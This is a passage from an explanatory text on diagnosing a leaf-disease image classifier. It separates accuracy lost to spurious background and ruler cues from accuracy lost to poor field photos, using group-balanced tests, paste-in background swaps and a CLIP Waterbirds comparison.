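With the groups in their training proportions, the model keeps 95% of its accuracy under blur and looks robust. But accuracy on the worst group, which was already low, falls to 81% of its clean value. The standard error for the worst group on clean pictures is 2.3 points with 400 pictures, and would be over 10 points with 20, too large for a useful comparison. The clinic would report a test on leaves from another region in the same way, keeping the groups the same size so that a change of source doesn't also change the mix of backgrounds.

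It is still unclear whether the model misses disease in the field because the background misleads it or because the field pictures are harder. Comparing both classes on both backgrounds can help distinguish these explanations. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports such a comparison for OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds. Accuracy on waterbirds was 88.3% on water and 70.1% on land, while accuracy on landbirds was 90.5% on water and 99.1% on land. Accuracy was lower for each kind of bird on the other's background, as expected if conflicting backgrounds mislead the model. If land scenes were just harder, accuracy should have been lower on land for both kinds of bird.

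In the clinic's results, moving from table to field lowers accuracy on diseased leaves by 28 points and raises it on healthy ones by 8. If field pictures were equally hard for both classes, the conflicting background would account for (28 + 8)/2 = 18 points of the drop on diseased leaves, and the harder pictures for (28 − 8)/2 = 10. But poor pictures could lower accuracy only on diseased leaves, because a diseased leaf looks healthy if its spots are too small or blurred to see.

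The clinic can avoid the assumption by cutting diseased leaves out of both kinds of picture and pasting each leaf onto two backgrounds from other photographs, a table and a field.

| Source of the diseased leaf | Pasted onto a table | Pasted onto a field |
|---|---|---|
| Table picture | 94% | 81% |
| Field picture | 79% | 66% |

Pasting a leaf onto a new background of the same kind lowers accuracy by 2 points, from the original 96% for table pictures and 68% for field pictures. Replacing a table background with a field lowers accuracy by 13 points, whichever kind of picture the leaf came from. Using a leaf from a field picture instead of a table picture lowers it by 15 points on either background. Conflicting cues therefore explain 13 of the 28 points, not 18, and the rest comes from how the leaves appear in the field pictures. The clinic then shrinks and blurs the leaves from the table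 pictures until they match those from the field pictures. Their accuracy on a table falls from 94% to 82%, so size and sharpness explain about 12 of the remaining 15 points.

The ruler should be tested both on its own and in combination with the background. Erasing it from table pictures lowers accuracy on diseased leaves by only 1 point, because the model can still use the table as a sign of disease. But adding a ruler to field pictures raises accuracy from 68% to 76%, so the erasure test alone would have wrongly suggested that the model ignores the ruler.

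Balancing the groups in training might recover some of the 13 points lost to the background, but it won't help with spots that don't show up in a poor photograph. The clinic needs sharper field pictures, taken closer to the leaf, to capture those.
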